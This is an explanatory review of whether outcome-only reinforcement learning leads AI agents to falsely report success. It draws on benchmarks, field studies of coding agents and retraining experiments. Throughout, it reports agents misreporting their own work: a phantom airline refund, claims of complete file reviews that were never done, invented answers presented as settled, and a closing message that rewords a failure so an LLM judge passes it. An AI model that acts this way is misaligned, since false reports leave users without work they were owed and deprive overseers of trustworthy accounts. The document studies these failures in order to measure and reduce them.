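# Does outcome-based reward make AI agents overclaim success on tasks they failed?

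## What outcome reward is, and what counts as overclaiming

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by operating software. They search files, run code or change database entries, and then tell the user what they did. Sometimes that account is false. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline's customer-service agent that told a customer it had updated a reservation and sent a $686 refund to their card, although the database had no record of this. A crash or a refusal would have alerted somebody, but this customer leaves thinking the matter is settled and never receives the money.

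Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. The score often depends only on the final result. Whether such scoring causes reports like the airline agent's depends on details of the scoring that the phrase "rewarding results" leaves out.

### From one attempt to a score

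Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an agent as a model together with the software that passes its tool calls to outside systems and returns the results. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task during training. It produces a transcript of every message, tool call and tool result, and usually ends with a final report, the closing message to the user. The rollout also leaves the world in some end state, such as a database with or without a refund recorded. The grader is the program, model or person that turns some part of the transcript and end state into a reward.

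An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on the final result of an attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated retail and airline service tasks, defines a reward of roughly this kind. It multiplies two yes-or-no checks, one for whether the final database matches the single correct version and one for whether the agent's replies contain the required facts. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever saves more money, and wants to hear both amounts. The agent scores 1 only if returning the bottle is the sole change to the database and the strings "54.04" and "41.64" appear somewhere in its replies. The formula doesn't test whether the rest of what the agent told the customer was true.

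A program can compute this reward by comparing databases, without anyone reading a transcript. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained customer-service agents on τ-bench tasks in *MUA-RL*. They add that this reward leaves the agent free to find its own way to complete the task and gives no credit for tool calls that merely have the right format. An earlier comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), recommends outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of performance exists. A database comparison is a reliable check on a refund, but it is incomplete because it doesn't cover the agent's message about the refund.

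Process supervision gives feedback on the intermediate steps instead. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a model's mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral, then used the marks to train a second model that scores solutions. Step labels show where a wrong solution contains a mistake, while an outcome label shows only that there is one. Step labels also catch solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, which an answer check would pass.

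### How the score reaches the words

The training method that recurs in research on this question is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts and the grader gives each a reward $r$. In the simplest version, a rollout's advantage, the number that decides how training treats it, is its reward minus the group's mean:

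$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose an agent attempts the airline refund in eight rollouts. Three put the refund in the database and earn a reward of 1, and the other five earn 0. The mean reward is 0.375, so each success gets an advantage of +0.625 and each failure gets −0.375. Training then makes the text of the three successes more probable and the text of the five failures less probable.

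*VeriGate* (2026) explains that under an outcome reward, GRPO assigns the same advantage to every step of a rollout. The greeting, the look-up of the wrong booking, the refund call and the closing message all get the same advantage. Zhao and colleagues exclude only tool results and the user's messages, which the model did not write. The closing message gets this credit even though the refund has already either gone through or failed by the time the agent writes it. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that words can receive credit or blame for an outcome they did not cause.

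If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so this part of the training neither encourages nor discourages false reports on tasks the model never solves. The original DeepSeekMath version also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, about 0.48 in the refund example, which would turn the two advantages into +1.29 and −0.77. This changes the size of each advantage but not its sign. Some recent work, including *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), omits the division.

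In DeepSeekMath's version of process supervision, a scoring model rates each step, and a word's advantage is the sum of the normalised ratings for its own step and all later ones. If the closing message counts as the last step, its advantage depends only on its own rating. Credit for the report would then be separate from how the rest of the task went, but this helps honesty only if the rating depends at least partly on whether the report is true.

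*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how finely a grader assigns credit from how much it can see. A grader can read an entire transcript and still return a single number. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) even defines outcome supervision as having every intermediate state in view but no label on any of them. Conversely, a grader could rate each of an agent's messages without access to the database, and it would have no way of catching an invented refund. To catch false reports, a grader first needs the evidence, but it may not use the evidence it has. Advani found that confident closing language swayed language-model judges even when they had the full record.

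### Failing, misreporting and deceiving

An overclaim is a final report in which the agent claims work or success that the transcript or the end state contradicts. Smyth and colleagues' standard example is an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened. False success is a narrower kind of overclaim in which the agent reports that it accomplished the task, but a check of the end state shows that it failed, as with the phantom refund. In an omission, the agent fails to disclose a gap in its work but doesn't explicitly deny it. An agent that reads half of a set of files and reports its findings without mentioning the other half has omitted something but has not overclaimed by this definition.

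Failure disclosure means that an agent acknowledges its attempt failed or is incomplete. Feng and colleagues measure it only among failed attempts, and they count both silence and false claims of success as non-disclosure. A model with a low disclosure rate may therefore be falsely claiming success or just stopping without comment.

Studies also differ in how broadly they define overclaiming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) includes claims that go beyond what the agent's records establish, even when nothing shows them to be false. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, counts a report as unsupported only when the records contradict it. An agent that ran two tests and announced that its code handles every possible input might be overclaiming under the first definition but not the second. Rates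 based on the two definitions are therefore not directly comparable.

All of these definitions distinguish misreporting from failing. As Yang and colleagues note, an agent can accurately describe an unfinished task or inaccurately describe successful work. If a coding agent truthfully reports that its program passed the tests it ran, AgentSWE does not count the report against it, even if the program later fails tests the agent never saw. Conversely, an agent asked to review forty files might read thirty, find the one serious bug, and write that it read all forty. The user would get an acceptable result but a false account of how far to trust it. Something close to this happened when Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files for agents to review. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review still reported the defect in about four checks out of ten. A reward based only on finding defects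 would have rewarded those runs too.

Deception is much harder to establish than overclaiming. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a developer's database was missing its tables. The agent added code to create them and said that this "ensures tables exist", but when the developer restarted the server, the same errors appeared. When challenged, the agent re-examined its code and found that the code was discarding every instruction it should have run, because each one began with a comment. The agent's claim was false, but nothing in the case suggests that the agent had evidence of the fault when it made the claim.

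AgentSWE records a case that looks less innocent. The model Qwen3.6 described a web-research agent it had built as complete and validated, with all citations resolving, one round after a judge had reported that no citations matched. The model had received that feedback, but a model can have a fact in its input and fail to use it. Feng and colleagues face the same problem when a model doesn't mention its error, because it may not have recognised the error or may have recognised it and not said so. Smyth and colleagues therefore define overclaiming without any inference about intent. Their definition leaves out some of what people most want to know about these systems, but the airline customer is short $686 whatever the model intended, and a researcher can apply the definition by checking a report against a log.

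### What the reward does with the report

Whether outcome-based reward makes agents overclaim depends on how the grader treats the report, and there are three possibilities.

An outcome reward may not depend on what the agent reports. Zhao and colleagues removed the check on what the agent tells the customer from the τ-bench tasks, because they had observed that it interfered with learning to use the tools. They trained their agents in groups of eight rollouts, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. An agent that failed therefore scored 0 whether it admitted the failure or claimed success. Since this reward does not favor false reports, any effect on honesty must be indirect, for instance because the closing message receives the same score as everything before it.

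A model may instead be rewarded for a claim that the grader cannot check. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that has to say whether a Python function is correct. The model can answer that the function is buggy and supply an input on which it fails, which a program can confirm. It can also answer that the function is correct, which no amount of testing can confirm. If the model is rewarded for answering "correct" whenever the tests find no bug, it will be rewarded for that answer on every buggy function whose bug the tests miss. Because the claim is itself the outcome being rewarded, this directly rewards false claims.

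Much agent work produces text, such as a code review or a research summary, and a grader may have little else to go on. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator that credits a stated accomplishment without checking the records rewards the report instead of the work. People commonly use "outcome-based" both for this kind of reward and for one that compares databases. The two create very different incentives, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

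Finally, the reward may score the report's accuracy. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI says it reduced false claims by its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding an honest admission of failure. Process supervision also appears as a remedy for overclaiming, but this method differs from it because the reward can be a single number at the end of the rollout. The grader does need enough evidence to tell an accurate report from an inaccurate one.

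### The comparison with people

Managers have long faced a similar choice about how to judge their staff. Under outcome accountability, people expect to answer for their results regardless of method, while under process accountability they expect to justify how they worked, whatever the result. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, observe that most real systems mix the two and that the argument over the proportions can become heated. Defenders of process accountability say that judging by results punishes people for bad luck. Their opponents reply that judging by procedure encourages ritual and gives people excuses for poor results.

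People are a natural comparison because human work is often set up in a similar way. Someone delegates a job, decides what to judge, and often relies on the worker's own account of what happened. Psychologists have also tested the choice of what to judge in controlled experiments. One important difference is that accountability affects people before anyone has judged them, through what they expect, whereas GRPO adjusts a model after its output is scored and does not depend on the model expecting a score.

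## How often agents report success they did not achieve

Published rates of false reporting by AI agents range from under 2% to over 80%, mostly because researchers differ in what they count and what they divide by. Some calculate the share of failed runs that ended in a false report. Others divide by all sessions, including the many in which the agent succeeded and had no failure to misreport.

### Reviews that skipped files

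The highest rates come from OverclaimBench, which Smyth and colleagues built to test whether agents accurately describe how much work they have done. Each of its five scenarios gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a one-page brief. In one, the agent audits the security of a billing service, and in another it checks 240 mathematical proofs before sign-off. The largest folder holds 519 documents from a software team's backlog. Every folder fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight commercial models tested, so length alone doesn't explain why a model would skip a file. The prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review and doesn't pressure it to exaggerate.

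The researchers ran twelve models twenty times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code-review scenarios, which left 1,140 runs. A program counted a file as touched if the transcript showed that the agent had received at least one line found in no other file in the folder. This standard is generous, since an agent could pass by reading one such line from each file. Even so, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

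For those 774 runs, a language-model judge compared the agent's report with the list of files it had and hadn't touched. The agent explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 runs, left the gap unmentioned in 213, and admitted it in 152. Smyth and colleagues count both the false claims and the omissions as misleading, so their headline figure is that 80.4% of incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. The false claims alone make up 52.8% of incomplete runs, or 35.9% of all runs. The judge seems fairly dependable. When the researchers collected eight verdicts on each run, all eight agreed 91.1% of the time, and most disagreements were about whether an agent had claimed full coverage or only failed to mention the gap.

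Models differed in how they misled. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs, but it left the gap unmentioned in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 denied the gap in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and admitted it in the rest. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 proofs and reported having read all of them in full. In another, GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. The same systems could also report accurately. In one run, Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named the largest group of unread ones as the main gap in its account.

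The researchers had planted one to four defects in each folder. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of them came from the proof review, where the defects were hardest to spot. Whatever they said afterwards, agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. A false claim therefore doesn't make the review itself worse, but it keeps the user from knowing to look again.

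If agents overclaim because the work is long, giving them help should reduce overclaiming. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six Claude and GPT models. In 600 runs, the prompt required the agent to hand substantial parts of the review to subagents, which are other agents that it starts and supervises. In another 600 runs, the prompt forbade this. The last row of the table is calculated from their counts.

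| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average per run | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that left a file untouched | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of those incomplete runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Smyth and colleagues emphasise the rise from 80.7% to 93.8% and conclude that subagents do not improve honesty. This fairly describes how agents behave once they have left a review incomplete. But someone who delegates a review doesn't know in advance whether it will be complete, and for them, requiring subagents cut the chance of a misleading report by about a third. The incomplete reviews in the two conditions may also differ in kind. With subagents, the main agent often relies on other agents' accounts of what they read, and Smyth and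 colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can relay such accounts without verifying them. Some of the individual comparisons also rest on very few runs. Opus 5's apparent rise from 75.0% to 83.3% misleading is based on only six runs with subagents in which it left a file untouched, five of which produced misleading reports.

The researchers deliberately made the scenarios demanding because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. They warn against applying the rates to agent work in general. The 80.4% figure covers only what agents say after cutting corners on long, tedious reviews, so it is not the chance that any given report is false.

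### The same failures over three denominators

Advani studied the customer-service setting that produced the phantom $686 refund, using 9,876 public runs by eight families of models on tau2-bench, a successor to τ-bench with the same kind of database check. The agents failed 1,730 of these runs. Advani sorted the closing messages of the failed runs by their wording, counting phrases like "has been processed" as claims of success and phrases like "I'm unable to" as honest failures. This gave 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, with 361 messages that matched both patterns or neither. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

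The 616 false successes are 35.6% of the failed runs but only 6.2% of all runs, because the agents usually succeeded. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, then 616 of 8,762 such claims, or 7.0%, were false. The 35.6% figure is the relevant one for studying how agents report failure, while the other two are closer to what a company's customers would experience.

Agents misreported between 13% (GPT-5.2) and 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Advani found that in these runs it tended to give reasons why the action should have worked without checking whether it had.

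The kind of task made an even larger difference. False success accounted for 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks. In the airline and retail simulations, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom simulation, the simulated customer can also act and can check the state independently. Advani presents the link between independent checking and fewer false successes as a hypothesis, since only one domain allows such checking and it contains just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks, such as troubleshooting a device, also differ from refunds and bookings in other ways. Even if the independent check is responsible, agents may be just as ready to overclaim. A customer who can see that the device still doesn't work may say so before the conversation ends.

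Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. Its agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Excluding runs that stopped without recording either, 75.8% of failed runs (1,425 of 1,879) recorded success. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never recorded a failure. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are now several generations old.

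In the two designs that Advani analysed, these older agents recorded success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those records were false. That is about 71%, compared with roughly 7% for the customer-service agents. Much of this tenfold difference arises because the older agents failed far more often, and only part of it reflects how they reported their failures.

### Why language-model judges missed it

A company that runs thousands of agents can't have people read every transcript, so an obvious substitute is another language model. Advani tested five models as judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) on 295 customer-service transcripts. They were scored by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen genuine success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. No judge exceeded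 0.65 with any prompt. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, did not help.

The judges gave too much weight to how the conversation ended. Deleting the agent's closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.576 to 0.640, the best result of any judge. Advani also found that every judge, with every prompt, tended to rate honest failures as clearer failures than false successes. The agent had failed in both, so a judge that followed what happened to the database would have rated them about equally. For the three judges that Advani examined more closely, the difference was between 0.27 and 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale. If a judge like this assigned the reward in training, an agent that had failed would score better by claiming success than by admitting the failure.

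Something else about the honest failures may have made them look worse in that comparison. Advani therefore took 50 of them and had GPT-4o rewrite only the closing message as a confident report of success, leaving the tool calls and their results unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases, or 24%. Wording alone can evidently mislead a judge, though in most cases it didn't.

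Cues other than confident language also mislead the judges. AppWorld's agents write no closing message, and judges that saw only the list of actions still scored no higher than 0.54. These judges tended to treat longer, more complicated series of actions as a sign of success, even if none of the actions changed anything. A simple statistical classifier of words and phrases did much better than the judges in both settings. When Advani had each method flag a tenth of the customer-service runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%.

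The judges in this test are older models, and newer ones do better on a related task. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra real work reports by coding agents, along with records of the work. When given a one-sentence prompt to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.7% of those that human annotators had marked. With instructions based on common types of false report, it found 87.0%, and about nine in ten of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. This task may well be easier, because the judge checks particular statements against a record and doesn't have to predict whether a whole job succeeded. But the result suggests that Advani's low scores reflect those judges and the question they had to answer, rather than a general limit on what a model can detect.

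### Reports in everyday coding work

Researchers chose the tasks in OverclaimBench and tau2-bench. To study ordinary work, several groups have used SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share in early 2026. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) covers about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff. A language model checked them for "overselling", meaning that the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete, or better verified, than the transcript supports.

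The study's main finding is that 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions contained severe overselling. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. In one severe case, a broken planning tool that was supposed to ask the user a series of questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented an answer to each question, saved them to a file of the user's decisions, and presented them to the user as settled. The user was confused about where the answers had come from.

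Most overselling was much milder than that. In one example from the judge's instructions, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent could not have seen it. With cases like this included, the judge found overselling in 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions. The headline figure covers only about one in nineteen of those sessions. It is a rate of serious incidents, so it isn't comparable with the rates from OverclaimBench, which have no severity threshold.

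Yang and colleagues found a similar rate when they checked agents' reports by hand. They took one work report from each of a random sample of SWE-chat sessions. One author checked each report against the records, and another verified the result. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Transluce counted a session if the agent oversold its work at any point, even if it later corrected itself, so one would expect its figure to be clearly higher than one based on single reports. It is slightly lower, which suggests that the human annotators were stricter than Transluce's judge or noticed more.

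Many of these claims accompanied real and often competent work. Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected, and 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the change the user had asked for was still missing. A grader that ran only those tests would have counted the job as a success. Resolving such problems took a median of three more messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, though a few cases took far longer.

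When rates are measured over whole jobs, the results from benchmarks and everyday use look closer. Agents overclaimed in 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs and falsely reported success in 6.2% of tau2-bench runs. The comparable figures for everyday coding are 34.7% of SWE-chat sessions and 37.2% of sampled reports. The near match between OverclaimBench and SWE-chat is partly coincidental, because the SWE-chat studies also count claims that are merely unsupported by the records. In sessions from Transluce's own staff, the same judge with the same instructions found overselling in only 5.7%, and severe overselling in 0.1%. This sixfold difference between two groups of users is a reason to be cautious about quoting a single rate for coding agents. Transluce also cautions against comparing models on these data, because developers give different models different work.

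### Complaints as evidence

In a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by announcing success too early. These roughly 3,640 episodes occurred in at most 18% of sessions, since some sessions may have had more than one.

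The true rate could be higher than that, because the method depends on somebody noticing a false report and objecting in writing. It misses cases where a developer believes the report or fixes the problem without mentioning it. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), 73 experienced users rated 23 kinds of failure by AI agents, and reporting actions that never happened was among those they considered both serious and hard to notice. Overall, they tended to expect the more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice.

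Mittal and colleagues also collected complaints from Reddit. They found 6,623 descriptions of failures in posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and 679 of them (10.3%) involved an agent misrepresenting what it had done. One user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed it. The researchers used Reddit to find out what kinds of failure exist, and they say the counts do not estimate how common each kind is. Their survey supports this, because how often Reddit users mentioned a kind of failure had almost no correlation with how many survey participants had experienced it.

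Tang and colleagues report that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. Complaints of all kinds became less frequent over the same period, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean more false reports. The mix of tools also changed. Inaccurate self-reporting made up a larger share of complaints about command-line agents (26.7%) than about agents built into a code editor (20.4%), and command-line sessions became more common in the later months. Within each group, the upward trend was not statistically significant. The data are consistent with agents making fewer mistakes overall while the accuracy of their reports improved more slowly, but they don't establish it.

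These field studies also overlap. SWE-chat supplied 5,785 of the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, and Yang and colleagues identified retracted claims by starting from annotations in that study. Where SWE-chat identifies the model, 94.9% of the responses come from Anthropic's Claude family. The studies use different methods, so their rough agreement lends some support to their findings. But the findings come from developers who share their logs publicly and mostly use one company's models, so they provide little evidence about private company work or other companies' agents.

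AI companies have much larger samples of their own. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (the safety reports that accompany a release) for its Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours in coding traffic, but they quote no rates for either. Broader statements about a model's honesty are a poor substitute for those rates because they can concern different behaviour. For example, Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models because it more often went along with system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew to be false. No one asked the agents in OverclaimBench to say anything untrue.

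### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The evidence appears to conflict on whether false reports of success are more common on harder tasks. In AppWorld, Advani found that false success made up 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks, 76.0% on the middle level and 70.1% on the hardest. Smyth and colleagues say that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2026 that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks.

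Both findings can be true, because Advani's percentages don't account for how often agents fail. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent fails 10% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and misreports its failures at Advani's rates. It would falsely report success on about 9% of easy tasks and 42% of hard ones. Users would receive several times as many false reports on hard tasks, even though the agent would misreport a somewhat smaller share of its failures there. Any agent that fails much more often on harder tasks would show the same reversal.

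The two results also concern different behaviours, cheating on a test and misreporting a failure, and an agent can do either without the other. Advani's result also comes from older models, of the GPT-4 generation, whereas METR tested models from early 2026. Settling whether the results really disagree would require testing one set of current models and counting both false reports and failures at each level of difficulty.

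Advani's figures suggest that false reports arise differently on easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, compared with 37 for agents that admitted failure, so they seem to have stopped too soon. On the hardest tasks, agents averaged 51 calls before falsely claiming success and 34 before admitting failure, so those that misreported their work had often done a good deal of it. OverclaimBench shows a similar mixture, with agents falsely reporting full coverage at similar rates whether they had seen under a tenth of the folder's text or almost all of it.

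### Different models, unknown rewards

Every study in this section measures models after training, and none varies the reward, so none tests whether reward causes overclaiming. Comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of reward either. GPT-5.2 misreports 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking misreports 79%. Their developers may have rewarded them differently, but the models also differ in training data, size and much else, any of which could affect how they report a failure. Smyth and colleagues removed one such difference by running four open-weight models in the same agent software. The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports still ranged from 65.0% to 85.1%, and the comparison doesn't link that range to reward.

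Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code and the appearance of completion because honest reporting is harder to measure. Smyth and colleagues offer a similar explanation but say that testing it was beyond the scope of their work. A test would require training copies of one model under different rewards and comparing what the copies report when they fail.

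## What happens to failure reports when only the task result is scored

In the airline refund example, three of eight rollouts succeed, so GRPO gives each success an advantage of +0.625 and each failure −0.375. Suppose all three successes and three of the five failures end with the agent telling the customer that the refund went through, while the other two failures end with the agent admitting that it didn't. Adding up the advantages for each kind of closing message gives a first estimate of how training affects it.

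Both admissions come from failed rollouts, so their total is 2 × (−0.375) = −0.75. The six claims of success come from three successes and three failures, so their total is 3 × 0.625 − 3 × 0.375 = +0.75. The two totals cancel because, as Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove, the advantages in a group always sum to zero. More generally, if $k$ of $G$ rollouts succeed and $a$ of the failures end in an admission, the claims of success receive

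$$k\left(1-\frac{k}{G}\right)-(G-k-a)\,\frac{k}{G}=\frac{ak}{G}$$

and the admissions receive $-ak/G$. As long as admissions occur only in failed rollouts, their total can never be positive. On this arithmetic, a reward that takes no account of the closing message still penalises honesty about failure.

### From credit to behaviour

The sum is only a rough illustration. It counts credit, so it predicts more false claims only if the agent doesn't distinguish them from true ones and credit for true claims carries over to false ones. Bottman and Oblomkov found such carry-over in their models. Training on correct programs changed how the models judged buggy ones, because an update moved the verdict on both kinds of program in nearly the same way. But an agent that admits failure only after failing must already have some information about how the attempt went, so the sum probably overstates the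 effect.

If an agent does use this information and the refund has failed, its closing message will get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.375, whatever it writes. Suppose it admits failure 40% of the time and claims success 60% of the time. Training makes whichever message it wrote less likely and the other more likely. False claims are penalised more often, but each penalty on the less common admission shifts the balance by more, and on average the two effects cancel exactly. GRPO can subtract a group average from every reward for the same mathematical reason. Mishra and colleagues show that subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on the model's choice leaves the expected update unchanged.

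The cancellation holds only on average, because a single update uses a handful of rollouts and will by chance favour one kind of message or the other. These shifts can accumulate if nothing in the reward corrects them. Admissions should therefore drift, rising in some runs and falling in others, unless credit for true claims carries over to false ones, in which case they should decline in run after run.

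Individual updates can also have side effects that neither prediction covers. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) found that a single GRPO update on a maths problem sometimes made the correct answers to that problem less likely. The wrong answers shared much of their reasoning with the correct ones, so penalising every word of the wrong answers also lowered the probability of the correct ones.

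The argument for drift also requires that the admission of failure come too late to change the result. When a model can say "I don't know" in place of an answer, doing so forfeits any chance of reward. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that if only success earns reward, a safe fallback is always worse than an attempt with a small chance of success. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on competition maths with a reward for correct answers, then gave them problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Training cut refusals by more than 80% in some cases, and afterwards no model refused more than 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems. That is a reason to expect more guessing from outcome reward, but it doesn't extend to a closing message about work already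 done, because guessing can no longer earn the agent any reward.

### Twenty retrainings of one model

Feng and colleagues tested what happens to failure reports by training the same small model many times. Their main task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. A program can check any answer exactly, so it is always clear whether an attempt failed.

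Before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to report failure by training it on 1,000 examples. Of these, 865 were correct solutions. The other 135 began with a model's real search on a puzzle altered to have no solution. The researchers cut off each search after at least eight attempts and added a short ending that accurately reported the failure. The experiment tested whether the model would keep reporting failure honestly after reinforcement learning.

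They then trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps, rewarding only solved puzzles. Each step used four puzzles with eight rollouts each. They repeated the training 20 times, varying the puzzle order and the random sampling. After each run, they drew 480 responses to the same 20 puzzles and measured how often the model disclosed its failure when it failed. A program searched the model's reasoning for phrases such as "unable to find". A person independently labelled 48 endings and agreed with the program on 44.

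The runs ended up with similar solve rates on the puzzle, between 34.0% and 49.0%, but their disclosure rates ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. The standard deviation of the disclosure rate across runs was 3.9 times that of the solve rate. The two rates were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of about −0.03.

On average, disclosure fell from 67.7% before training to 62.8% after it. Ten runs finished above the starting level and ten below. With this much variation between 20 runs, the standard error of the average is about 4 percentage points, so the 4.9-point fall could easily be chance. The standard deviation between runs grew gradually, from about 6 points after 15 steps to 18.5 points after 300, and a run's rank halfway through barely predicted its rank at the end. This looks much more like random drift than a consistent trend towards false claims.

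The researchers had chosen the 20 test puzzles because the starting model failed on them and admitted it, which might have exaggerated the variation. But on 80 other puzzles, the disclosure rate still ranged from 12% to 88%.

In some of the undisclosed failures, the model presented its wrong answer as correct. In one, it had to make 10 from 3, 5, 18 and 19. It wrote "Yes! Verify", followed by two correct subtractions that ended in 10 but left out the 19. It then submitted a different expression, which equals 15. Across the 20 runs, the model made false claims of this kind in 9% to 28% of its failures, with an average of 18%. In 19 runs of a larger model with 7 billion parameters, the rate ranged from 2% to 59% and averaged 27%. These rates describe the models after training, so they don't by themselves show that training made false claims more common.

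### Other models and a second task

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models, a second task and a different training algorithm. In the second task, the model had to find the shortest path through a small grid with blocked cells.

| Setting | Retrainings | Failure disclosure | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 20 | 25.7–90.3% | 34.0–49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, separate warm start | 20 | 17.1–89.5% | 53.0–74.0% |
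| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 7.2–90.3% | 37.5–49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.0–98.6% | 46.0–61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.0–77.0% | 15.0–56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown, no warm start | 8 | 5.6–62.8% | 30.2–61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown, PPO in place of GRPO | 8 | 67.3–81.4% | 22.7–26.3% |

The shortest-path result is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that scoring only the task result steadily discourages models from admitting failure. Before reinforcement learning, the model in that experiment admitted failure in only 9 of 75 sampled responses. After training that never rewarded an admission, the model from at least one run admitted nearly all its failures.

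The results for the two largest models are harder to interpret because their solve rates also varied widely. The 32-billion-parameter model had no warm start, only a prompt instruction to report failures, so the variation in reporting doesn't depend on first teaching the model a particular report. Before training, it reported about 64% of its failures with this instruction and none without it.

Not every model showed the large variation. Three runs of Llama-3.2-3B differed by about 19 points, and three runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model differed by less than 8. Gemma-2-2B didn't reproduce the main pattern either, and Phi-4 kept admitting its failures in every run. Three runs are too few to show that these models are stable, since three of the original 20 could have been close together by chance. Still, these results make it unsafe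 to assume that every model behaves like Qwen.

### How runs with the same reward diverge

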